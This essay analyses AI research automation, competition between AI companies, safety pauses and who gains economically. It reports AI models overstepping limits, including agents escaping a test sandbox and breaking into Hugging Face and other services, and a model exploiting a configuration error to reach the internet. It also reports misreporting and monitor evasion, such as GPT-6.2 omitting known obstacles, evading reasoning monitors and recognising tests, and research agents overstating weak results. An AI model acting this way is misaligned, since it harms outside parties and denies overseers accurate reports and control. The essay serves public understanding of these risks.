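GovAI's summary also points out that only thousands of people work on frontier AI research, and that companies could copy automated researchers until they had the equivalent of millions. But research would likely speed up by much less than the number of copies suggests. With computing power fixed and the two-thirds weight from above, a thousand times as many researchers would do only ten times as much research. At λ = 0.7, progress would initially be about five times as fast as before.

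In this example, each doubling takes longer than the last, but the first three together take only slightly longer than one doubling took before automation. So the warning doesn't depend on progress continuing to accelerate. A one-off increase in the number of researchers could produce several years' worth of progress in one year before the pace slowed.

The paper describes its evidence as preliminary and, according to InfoCom, lists limited hardware, incomplete automation and diminishing returns as possible obstacles. It contains few new measurements, but it shows that senior people at two competing companies take the possibility seriously enough to ask governments to prepare for it.

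### Research that nobody can check automatically

In most tests of automated AI research, agents try to improve a number, such as the speed of a program. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested something closer to a researcher's job. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, computers for experiments and access to the web.

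The original papers' authors then graded the agents' papers as they would any conference submission and rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and presented weak negative results as real findings.

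The agents also failed to use criticism. Kirgis and colleagues told them to send their drafts to AI reviewers, and in dozens of rounds no reviewer recommended acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the problems the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Both agents finished with hours to spare and more than half of the $3,000 unspent, so more time or money would probably not have fixed these papers.

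Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own software for running agents, and found almost all the same faults. The original software is therefore less likely to have caused them.

The study's graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Anonymous reviewers would avoid those biases, but they often disagree. When NeurIPS gave the same submissions to two separate committees, about half of the papers accepted by one were rejected by the other. The low scores and the specific faults make it unlikely that bias alone explains the rejections. But the study covered only two papers, so it can't show how often agents would fail, and newer models may do better.

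AI has meanwhile advanced quickly in mathematics. When FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard problems with known answers, opened in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version of the set in September 2026. A month later, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many include a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on which Levent Alpöge worked with Claude followed in November.

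| Work | Who or what checked it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Software, against known answers | 97.6% correct |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Lean, in many cases | OpenAI warns that results without a Lean proof may contain errors |
| Riemann Hypothesis | Several computer checks and independent mathematicians | The mathematicians think it almost certainly valid |
| Two AI research papers | The original authors | Both rejected |

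A computer check is strong evidence that a proof contains no logical errors. Someone still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians meant, which is much easier than checking the whole proof.

The gap between mathematics and AI research probably reflects how developers train their models. They can reward a model for millions of correct proofs because a computer can easily check each one. No computer can easily judge whether a research question was worth asking, or whether a disappointing result means that the agent should start again. In November Kapoor and colleagues wrote that the gap was growing and that they would repeat their tests regularly with better models.

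Much of AI research can be scored, however, and agents could speed up that part first. The NanoGPT speedrun, for example, is a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements had made the training 33 times as fast, and that METR estimates a further 1 per cent gain takes people about 16 hours of work. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 on improving an already well-tuned version, and they made only small contributions, so a clear score apparently doesn't guarantee progress once people have found most of the easy gains. Yet Kirgis and colleagues list another experiment on the same contest whose developers reported that agents beat their human baseline.

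Cunningham and colleagues show how rapid progress on the checkable part could stall. Suppose two steps each take half the computing power needed to train a model, and AI improves only one of them. Even if that step came to need no computing power, training would still need half as much as before, so its efficiency could only double. Further progress would then depend on the step that AI couldn't improve. They call this a growth spurt, and it would look much like the start of a lasting acceleration.

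Improvements in the checkable part of AI research could also help with the rest. An agent working only to raise its score might discover a way for models to learn from much less data. The Riemann Hypothesis is also an awkward case for the view that AI lacks judgement, because finding such a proof takes many decisions about what to try. Alpöge guided Claude, however, so it isn't clear who made those decisions. If a model produced a comparable proof alone, that would weaken the view that open-ended research must remain beyond AI, although a mathematician still begins with a clear question.

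### Observations that would settle it

The most useful experiments would have to take place inside AI companies. A company could give some randomly chosen research teams its newest model and others an older one, then compare how much research each team finished. If several new models in a row raised research effort by more than 15 per cent for each point on Epoch's index, the loop would have passed Cunningham and colleagues' threshold. The experiment has to measure what the teams discover rather than how many lines of code they write.

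To test how much the shortage of chips matters, a company could run a similar experiment, giving one team ten times as many AI researchers as another but the same computing power. If chips have the two-thirds weight, the larger team should do only about twice as much research. If it did seven or eight times as much, the main argument against a software-only acceleration would be much weaker. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest the cheaper method of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

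Outsiders can look for signs of self-improvement in Epoch's index. If it rose by more than 30 points in a year, about twice the recent pace, while computing power and staff grew no faster than before, self-improvement would be the most likely cause. A jump over one or two months would be weaker evidence, because it could be temporary. If AI did 90 per cent of Anthropic's research by the company's own measure and the index still rose by only 15 points a year, the remaining 10 per cent or the supply of chips would be holding back progress.

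Kirgis and colleagues' test would be more convincing with dozens of papers and with graders who didn't know which ones AI had written. If experts accepted the agents' papers about as often as human researchers' papers, that would remove the best current evidence that AI can't do open-ended research. METR would also need tasks that take skilled people weeks, so that its chart could again show whether the pace was changing.

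Companies hold most of the other evidence. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running AI researchers, although OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The September paper recommends that governments place auditors inside the companies and require the companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models improve and how they spend their money. Until governments do this, a company could pass the threshold months before outsiders saw any sign of it in its next public model.

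## Whether competition makes AI safer or more dangerous

A company whose research was speeding up would have to decide how cautious to be while its competitors kept going. Narayanan and Kapoor expect self-interest to keep companies careful, because poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Many alignment researchers expect competition to make them less careful, because precautions take time that a rival can use to get ahead. Which view is right depends largely on whether the company or other people would suffer the harm.

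### The market's case for safety

Customers can quickly leave an AI developer whose product fails. Evans argues that easy switching between models is bad for developers' profits. Easy switching also means that a developer whose AI agent deletes customers' records could lose those customers within days, and other potential customers would hear about the failure before buying.

Courts also put pressure on companies to take precautions. In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for negligence. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution whose cost, *B*, is less than the probability of an accident without it, *P*, multiplied by the resulting loss, *L* (*B* < *P* × *L*). Under this test, it would be negligent to skip a $1 million safeguard against a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $5 billion loss, because the expected loss is $5 million.

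Insurers also want to prevent accidents. In the 1890s, electric wiring was causing fires in American buildings, so fire insurers paid for a laboratory to test electrical equipment. It became Underwriters Laboratories, and manufacturers sought its approval because buyers and insurers trusted it.

Competitors copy safety practices that improve a company's standing. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

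Safety work can even make a product worth buying. In 2022 OpenAI used people's ratings to train a version of GPT-3 to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large.

### Harms that buyers don't bear

Leaded petrol shows that competition doesn't always make products safer. From the 1920s, oil companies added lead to petrol because it was a cheap way to make engines run better. Drivers got the benefit, but everyone nearby breathed the lead. Competition didn't remove it, because a company that left it out would have had to sell worse or more expensive fuel. American regulators began to phase it out in the 1970s.

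AI safeguards can have the same problem. A company in a competitive market will include a safeguard only if customers would pay more for it than it costs, even when the harm it prevents to other people would justify the cost. Suppose a safeguard adds $20 to the cost of serving a customer, who would pay $5 for it, and spares other people $100 worth of harm. Its benefits are about five times its cost, but the customer could save $20 by switching to a rival without it and lose only $5 worth of protection. If prices fall close to costs, as Arvind Narayanan and Akash Kapur expect for raw model output in *Up the Stack*, no company could absorb the difference for long.

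For safeguards against misuse, *v* is often negative. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before GPT-6 Astra was released, warned customers that safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defending against hackers. These checks protect people whom criminals might otherwise attack, but they offer little to honest programmers, and criminals prefer the supplier with the loosest checks.

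Buyers can also reward only the behavior they can see. They will notice if a model deletes their files, but they may not notice if it skips a step and reports the job as finished.

Liability can make companies take account of moderate harms to outsiders. But victims first have to trace the harm to a particular model, and no company can pay more than it owns, a limit the legal scholar Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in 1986. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. Suppose a precaution would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that would cost the world $20 trillion. The expected harm is $20 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $1.3 billion, so it has no financial reason to spend more than $1.3 billion on the precaution.

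Shareholders have even less reason to worry about the worst case. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*), yet its shares closed 17 per cent above their offer price. Investors could have believed the warning and bought anyway, because a disaster that killed everyone would make every other investment worthless too.

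### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI. The model has five variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to µ.
- µ is the importance of skill. When µ is large, a team gains little by cutting corners because differences in skill usually decide the race.
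- *s* is a team's caution, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
- *e* is enmity. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins. At 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's caution. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0.

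Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows how capable either team is. They start with complete caution, and each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If one team lowers its caution by 0.01, its chance of winning rises to about 51 per cent. A win is worth *s*, the team's level of caution, which starts at 1, so the gain is 0.01. The loss is an extra 0.01 chance of disaster in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway, or 0.005. The team therefore gains by being less cautious, and the other team reasons the same way. They stop when *s* reaches 0.5, where the gain has shrunk to 0.005 and equals the loss.

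Each team still wins half the time because both have cut corners equally. But the winner now causes a disaster half the time, so each team's chance of building a safe AI has fallen from 50 to 25 per cent. Both would have done better if neither had cut corners.

When the teams know nothing about capability, they choose a caution level of *s* = µ/(*en*), or complete caution if that figure is 1 or more. With five teams, caution falls to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises to 80 per cent. Caution falls because each team now wins only a fifth of the time. Being less careful therefore seldom spoils a win the team would have had anyway, but it still improves the team's chance of winning by as much as before.

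Better information about rivals can also raise the risk. Suppose everyone knows that one team's capability is 0.8 and the other's is 0.7. If the leader chose a caution of 0.5, its score would be 0.3, and the second team would choose 0.39 to win, because a 39 per cent chance of success is better than losing. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its caution to 0.1, the size of its lead. The second team then can't get ahead even with no precautions, and the risk of disaster is 90 per cent. More generally, the winner's caution equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Extra teams increase the risk because the best two are likely to be closer in capability.

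The table gives the risk of disaster when µ and *e* are both 1.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Both effects have exceptions, but lower enmity always helps. If µ is 5, *e* is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and about 1 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others. If µ is 1 and *e* is 0.5, the risk with two teams is 56 per cent if each knows only its own capability, 42 per cent if they know each other's, and zero if they know nothing about capability.

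The effect of information complicates the case for companies publishing their AI systems' latest capabilities, which both camps supported in their joint statement in Asterisk. But the model covers only information about capability. Nobody in it can inspect a rival's precautions, as an outside auditor would.

### What the model assumes

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the first AI determines the whole outcome. In the market Evans describes, developers overtake one another every few weeks, so a company that finishes second loses some sales but can try again. Being first would matter far more if AI began to improve itself quickly.

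The model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader objected that teams may have to make their systems safe for them to work in the real world. The model can account for this if *d* is the share of a team's caution that slows it down, so that its score is *c* − *ds*. Caution then becomes µ/(*den*), and in the first two-team example a *d* of 0.5 is enough to restore complete safety.

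The value of *d* varies by precaution. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions improved the product, so its *d* was probably below zero. Guarding a company's own research computers clearly takes resources. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring its models uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as running them. The objection is therefore strongest for safety features that customers want, which the market would supply anyway.

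Other assumptions make the model understate the danger. Teams in the model know exactly how much risk they are taking, but real companies have to guess, and the company that most underestimates the danger will take the fewest precautions, which makes it more likely to win. The winner in the model also loses everything it hoped to gain if there is a disaster, whereas a real company might do great harm to other people and survive.

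Finally, the teams have no chance to learn from smaller accidents, and no government or agreement restrains them. In 2026 the leading companies had several such accidents, and their responses are some evidence of how they behave under competition.

### Anthropic drops a promise

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if it couldn't keep its safeguards ahead of its models' abilities. The third version of the policy, effective February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had made a similar exception in April 2025, writing that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

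Anthropic gave up one of its best-known promises, even though a reputation for safety helps it attract staff and customers. The market case predicts this poorly, but the race model predicts it well, because in that model a leader that can see its rivals decides how cautious to be based on the size of its lead.

A reasonable defence of Anthropic's position is that a careful company achieves little by stopping if careless ones carry on. If one team in the first two-team example returned to complete caution while the other stayed at 0.5, the careless team would win seven times out of eight, and the risk of disaster would fall only from 50 to 44 per cent.

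But that calculation assumes the rival doesn't react. If the rival knew the careful team was bound by its promise, its best choice would be to raise its caution to about 0.82. It would already be the likely winner, so it would have more to lose from a disaster and less to gain from extra speed. The overall risk would fall to 12 per cent. The careful team would gain too, since its chance of building a safe AI would rise from 25 to 33 per cent.

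A promise by one company can be worth making if it has few rivals and they believe it. With half a dozen developers it would achieve much less, because the other five would still race one another. Anthropic's revision had no immediate effect that outsiders can measure, since the company wasn't pausing at the time, but rivals learned from it that they could no longer count on Anthropic to stop.

### The July incident

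In July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled environment. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and of four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Hugging Face was a bystander, so it couldn't have protected itself by choosing a different AI supplier.

In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its commercial products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, OpenAI already had adequate protection but used it for customers and not for this test. On the market case, we would expect this when the potential victims are outsiders.

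OpenAI said it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which didn't include every test in which models used tools. This gap in monitoring is weaker evidence of a race. A company in a hurry would want to save the cost of monitoring, but OpenAI may have misjudged which tests were dangerous.

### Two pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models on research computers where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside systems during tests, stopped its external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Anthropic described its steps in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August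 2026).

The race model in its strictest form predicts no pauses when rivals are this close. The companies paused anyway, so at least one of its assumptions failed, most likely the assumption that the winner takes everything. The market case explains the pauses better, because the attack on Hugging Face was public and embarrassing. But real fear of the technology would also explain them. OpenAI also had a second reason to pause, since early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

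OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The Paypers cites a Reuters source who said in October that OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $50 billion. At that rate, $15 million is less than three hours of revenue. The delay to research probably cost far more, though outsiders can't measure how much.

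There is little sign that rivals gained from the August pause. Anthropic, the closest competitor, was slowing its own work in the same weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and the same source said its growth then accelerated. Axios had put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion in late September, so the exact figures are unreliable, but both reports describe fast growth.

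Despite a first round of repairs, a research model used a configuration error in September to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on October 1 after the company had cut off internet access. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the new environment, and they found several previously unknown flaws. One was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, so this safety work also helped people outside the company.

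OpenAI also searched its records for other incidents and informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If many of them learned of this activity only from OpenAI, the company could not have faced lawsuits or lost customers over it before disclosing it. Two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had repaired every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but as of October they had not yet checked the repairs.

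OpenAI has presented its August pause as proof that it will slow or stop development when it can't make a system safe enough. Unlike Anthropic's revised policy, that commitment doesn't mention having a lead over competitors. But it applies when a risk is "unacceptable", and OpenAI judges that for itself, so the wording leaves the company ample room to continue under pressure.

### A withheld model and its replacement

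In late September OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). According to Stanciuc (*OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, 2026), the model failed safety tests, including tests of honesty. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also dissatisfied with how well the model stayed within its authority and how it described its work to users.

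OpenAI's decision to hold back the model is the best evidence of the year for the market case. A business that gives an agent access to its files wants one that follows instructions and reports honestly, so OpenAI had a commercial reason not to release a model that did these things badly. Under the strict race model, OpenAI would have released it anyway. But the decision is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a model that served its customers well but endangered other people.

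OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. It had planned to release the earlier model in October, so customers waited two to seven weeks longer for an upgrade and could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI set the new model's basic prices 20 per cent below GPT-6 Astra's and claimed that the new model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at 5 per cent of the cost.

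GPT-6.2 wasn't clearly safer than GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section on "blocker deception". According to the card's summary, which Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely "to omit known obstacles when reporting" its work, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes even its unchanged scores less reassuring.

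OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 partly because of how the model reported its work, and on one measure of such reporting its replacement was worse than GPT-6, the model customers already had. The company may have fixed the most serious faults and accepted a smaller one. Or it may have lowered its standard because it was about to lose ground to Anthropic, which went public two days after the release. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing GPT-6.1's results on the same tests, because the quoted comparison is only with GPT-6.

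It isn't clear whether Anthropic gained from the delay. Its prospectus reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), but that period ended before any of the pauses. Anthropic's valuation and share price then moved too much for any benefit from OpenAI's delay to be visible. Prospective investors had valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October, but were discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell on November 5. On the day after the debut, the Nasdaq lost more than 5 per cent and Anthropic's shares fell to $88.30, as IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic's 5 Biggest Rivals* reports. OpenAI was still able to raise money in November at a valuation of about $1.25 trillion.

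### Limits of a one-year record

Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without competitors. It might have monitored the July test properly, or made the same mistake, as government laboratories with no commercial rivals have. Comparing companies under more and less competitive pressure would help, but the leading developers all face much the same pressure.

The public record is also biased towards the market case, because companies announce their pauses but rarely disclose the precautions they skip. OpenAI reported its agents' unauthorised activity at more than 100 organisations only after the Hugging Face attack prompted it to investigate. A fair count would require access to companies' private decisions, including releases that managers approved although staff wanted to delay them.

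A record without a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety. If each major release had an independent 14 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance that 20 releases would pass without one. Twenty safe releases would therefore be good evidence only against risks above 14 per cent per release, and a far smaller risk would still be intolerable if the harm were permanent.

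The pauses of 2026 also set companies back less than a longer pause might, because they lasted weeks, affected only part of each company's work and left existing products on sale. If AI made research six times as fast, a two-week pause would give up about twelve weeks of progress at today's pace, and a competitor that kept going might be hard to catch. Companies would then have the strongest reason to continue just when a mistake would be most dangerous, unless they could agree to slow down together.

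## Who gains under each view

Companies race to build better AI partly because they expect the winner to become very rich. But Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2 per cent of the value they created between 1948 and 2001, while consumers got nearly all the rest through lower prices.

Nordhaus compared profits with productivity growth across American business outside farming. If innovators kept much of what their ideas saved, profits should have risen clearly when productivity grew faster, but they barely did. He concluded that innovators at first kept about 7 per cent of the savings, and that competition reduced this share by about 20 per cent a year. Suppose an idea saves the economy $100 a year forever. The innovator earns $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and less than $1 in the tenth. At a discount rate of 9 per cent, the savings are worth about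 $1,110 today and the innovator's profits about $24, or roughly 2 per cent of the savings.

### Containers and computers

Nordhaus's figure is an average, and some technologies have made their owners far richer than others. The economist Carlota Perez attributes part of the difference to timing. She divides each technological revolution into two periods. During installation, new industries appear, investors rush in and a bubble forms. Deployment follows the crash. Companies turn the technology into dependable products and regulation helps to spread the gains, until markets fill up and growth slows. In *What Is AI's Place in History?*, Perez (2024) argues that a technology can be revolutionary without starting a revolution of its own, and she treats AI as part of the computer revolution that began with the microprocessor in the 1970s.

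Jerry Neumann, a retired venture investor, used her scheme in a 2025 essay for the business magazine Colossus. He argued that AI comes too late in the computer revolution to make most of its builders rich. When personal computers appeared in the 1970s, IBM and other established manufacturers ignored them because their customers weren't asking for such machines. That gave companies such as Apple several years to grow. Established companies haven't ignored AI, so its inventors have faced powerful competitors from the start.

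Neumann compares AI to container shipping. In 1956 Malcom McLean's company launched the first container ship, which saved the cost of loading and unloading goods piece by piece. Once the idea looked workable, around 1965, every large shipping line adopted it. They built too many ships, fought a price war, and then merged or formed cartels. McLean sold his company in 1969, and Neumann can find only one other investor who became richer from containers themselves. Companies such as IKEA and Walmart, which used cheap shipping to sell cheap goods, did much better.

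If AI follows this pattern, a few model developers will survive, funded and owned by the largest technology companies. Neumann expects the best investments to be in businesses in fields such as health care, education and finance that use AI to lower their costs. But competition will force these businesses to pass most of the savings on to consumers. Services that must be delivered in person will become relatively more expensive.

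If only a few AI developers survive, they might keep their prices high. A few companies also came to dominate shipping, yet sea freight became much cheaper from about 1980. AI customers can expect a similar fall in prices only if open models remain good enough to limit what the surviving developers charge.

In computing, Microsoft, Google and Apple kept large profits for decades because users and software makers found it hard to leave them. In November 2026 Apple was worth about $5.1 trillion and Microsoft $3.8 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation*.

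Even these companies may have kept only a small part of the value they created, with most of it going to their users. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up search engines for a year. The median answer in 2017 was about $17,500, while Google's American revenue that year was roughly $160 per person. People probably exaggerate in such surveys, but even if search were worth only a tenth of what they said, Google's revenue would be less than a tenth of that value.

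### When machines replace workers

Cheap services help people who have money to spend, and most people get their money from work. The case for optimism about consumers therefore depends on what AI does to wages.

Let *K* be the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labour. In a standard economic model, the ratio of capital's share of income to labour's share is proportional to

(*K*/*L*)^((σ − 1)/σ),

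where σ is the elasticity of substitution, the measure of how easily capital replaces labour. Suppose capital receives 40 per cent of income and labour 60 per cent, and capital per worker then rises tenfold. At σ = 0.8 the exponent is −0.25, so the ratio falls from 0.67 to 0.37 and labour's share rises to 73 per cent. At σ = 1.5 the exponent is one third, so the ratio rises to 1.44 and labour's share falls to 41 per cent.

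In one economic model, adding machines that need operators makes those operators scarce and valuable. If the machines can run without operators, most of the extra income goes to the machines' owners.

| | Labour's share | Average wage | Total income from capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.8 | 73% | 2.6 times as high | 1.5 times as high |
| σ = 1 | 60% | 2.5 times as high | 2.5 times as high |
| σ = 1.5 | 41% | 2.1 times as high | 4.6 times as high |

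Wages more than double in every row, so a falling labour share needn't make workers poorer. It does increase inequality if few people own much capital. But the model assumes that the number of machines grows while the range of jobs they can do stays the same.

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh drop that assumption in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They rank all the tasks in the economy by complexity and suppose that AI gradually becomes able to do harder ones. If there are always enough very complex tasks left for people, wages can rise forever. If task complexity has an upper limit and AI reaches it, wages collapse, because no employer will pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work. Wages can also fall earlier if AI takes over tasks faster than the economy builds capital for the displaced workers to use. Full automation takes about 20 years in one of their scenarios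 and about five in another.

Daron Acemoglu forecasts much smaller gains over the next decade than Goldman Sachs does. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI could affect about 20 per cent of the work in the economy, and that using it would be profitable within ten years for 23 per cent of that work, or 4.6 per cent of all work. If AI cuts the cost of that 4.6 per cent by about 14 per cent, productivity rises by less than 0.7 per cent over the decade. With some extra investment, the economy grows by about 1 per cent more than it would without AI, compared with the 7 per cent that Goldman Sachs forecast.

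Acemoglu's method is sound for a small change, but he based his estimates of cost savings on experiments with early chatbots and left out new products and scientific discoveries. His forecast would be far too low if AI agents can do whole jobs. Korinek and Suh's work has the opposite weakness, because its most dramatic results depend on assuming that AI will master every task. They disagree with Acemoglu mainly about what AI will be able to do, and much less about how wages would respond.

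In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the Stanford economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ask who would own the capital after full automation. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was probably wrong about the past, because tools are worth less when there aren't enough workers to use them. If machines no longer need workers, the rich can go on accumulating capital without its losing value in this way.

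Suppose one family has $1 million and earns 8 per cent a year, while another has $50,000 and earns 4 per cent. If both reinvest everything, the first is 20 times as rich at the start and about 130 times as rich after 50 years. Today the second family can partly catch up by working, but full automation would remove that option.

In Forethought's interview *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, Trammell adds that poor countries might stop catching up with rich ones, and that the best returns are already moving into private markets, which most savers can't enter. Partial automation could have a similar but milder effect. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2019) developed a theory in which automation raises the return on wealth as well as changing wages, so people who own a lot gain from both.

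Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes Trammell and Patel's claims that labour's share of income will fall to zero and that a global progressive tax on capital is "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality. He also says the debate confuses separate issues, including how quickly equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. Owners whose machines wear out quickly must spend much of their income replacing them, so their fortunes grow more slowly. A tax on capital can discourage investment and so reduce wages, although this would matter less once wages were only a small part of income.

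Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions* summarises two further objections from Ben Thompson. The first is that people found new work when machines replaced farm labour. This is a good reason to doubt that full automation will happen, but it does not show what would follow if it did, since farm workers moved into jobs that machines couldn't do. His second objection, which is harder to answer, is that it is contradictory to imagine AI taking over everything while property law stays as it is. Shares are worth something only while courts and police enforce ownership, and full automation could change whom they obey.

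### Early evidence

Chip makers have gained most so far, as Ben Thompson observed. Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (August 2026) reports that $89 billion of the $96 billion came from data centres. Nvidia's revenue that quarter was more than five times Anthropic's from July to September.

Anthropic's figures are public because it became the first major frontier developer to sell shares on the stock market. It priced them at $83 each on November 18 and raised $81.3 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). At that price Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including stock options and similar claims. The next day the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. At the closing price, Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion including those claims,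 according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

*Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. Sales grew by 47 per cent between the second and third quarters, but the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (The Tech Portal, 2026) reports that the company has also promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. That is about 11 years of revenue at October's rate. The loss and the spending commitments fit the commercial view that suppliers of scarce computing power are taking much of the money. The growth in sales fits the commercial view less well, because customers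 who saw all models as interchangeable would have had little reason to buy so much more from one of the expensive sellers.

The share price implies that investors expect AI developers to do much better than past innovators. At 25 times earnings, a company worth $1.5 trillion needs about $60 billion of yearly profit. Neumann converts Goldman Sachs's forecast into about $7 trillion of extra output. If innovators kept 2 per cent of that, they would together earn about $140 billion a year, including the chip designers' profits, and Anthropic alone would need more than 40 per cent of it. Investors are betting that AI will have a much larger effect than Goldman Sachs forecast or that its makers will keep an unusually large part of the gains.

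People who owned Anthropic before the listing have already gained. Mint cites estimates that each of the seven founders held about $20 billion of shares, and that around 2,800 employees held at least $1 million each. Neumann allowed that a few early arrivals would make fortunes, so these gains don't contradict his theory. The returns to investors who bought at the listing are a better test of it.

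The clearest sign of losses among workers is at the start of their careers. Using the payroll records of millions of Americans, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. But the title of their update begins "No Widespread Displacement", and their first results, from 2025, showed that employment of older workers in the same jobs had held steady or grown.

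A Danish study found no such losses. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, they could rule out average effects on pay or hours larger than about 1 per cent. Workers said AI saved them only about 3 per cent of their time.

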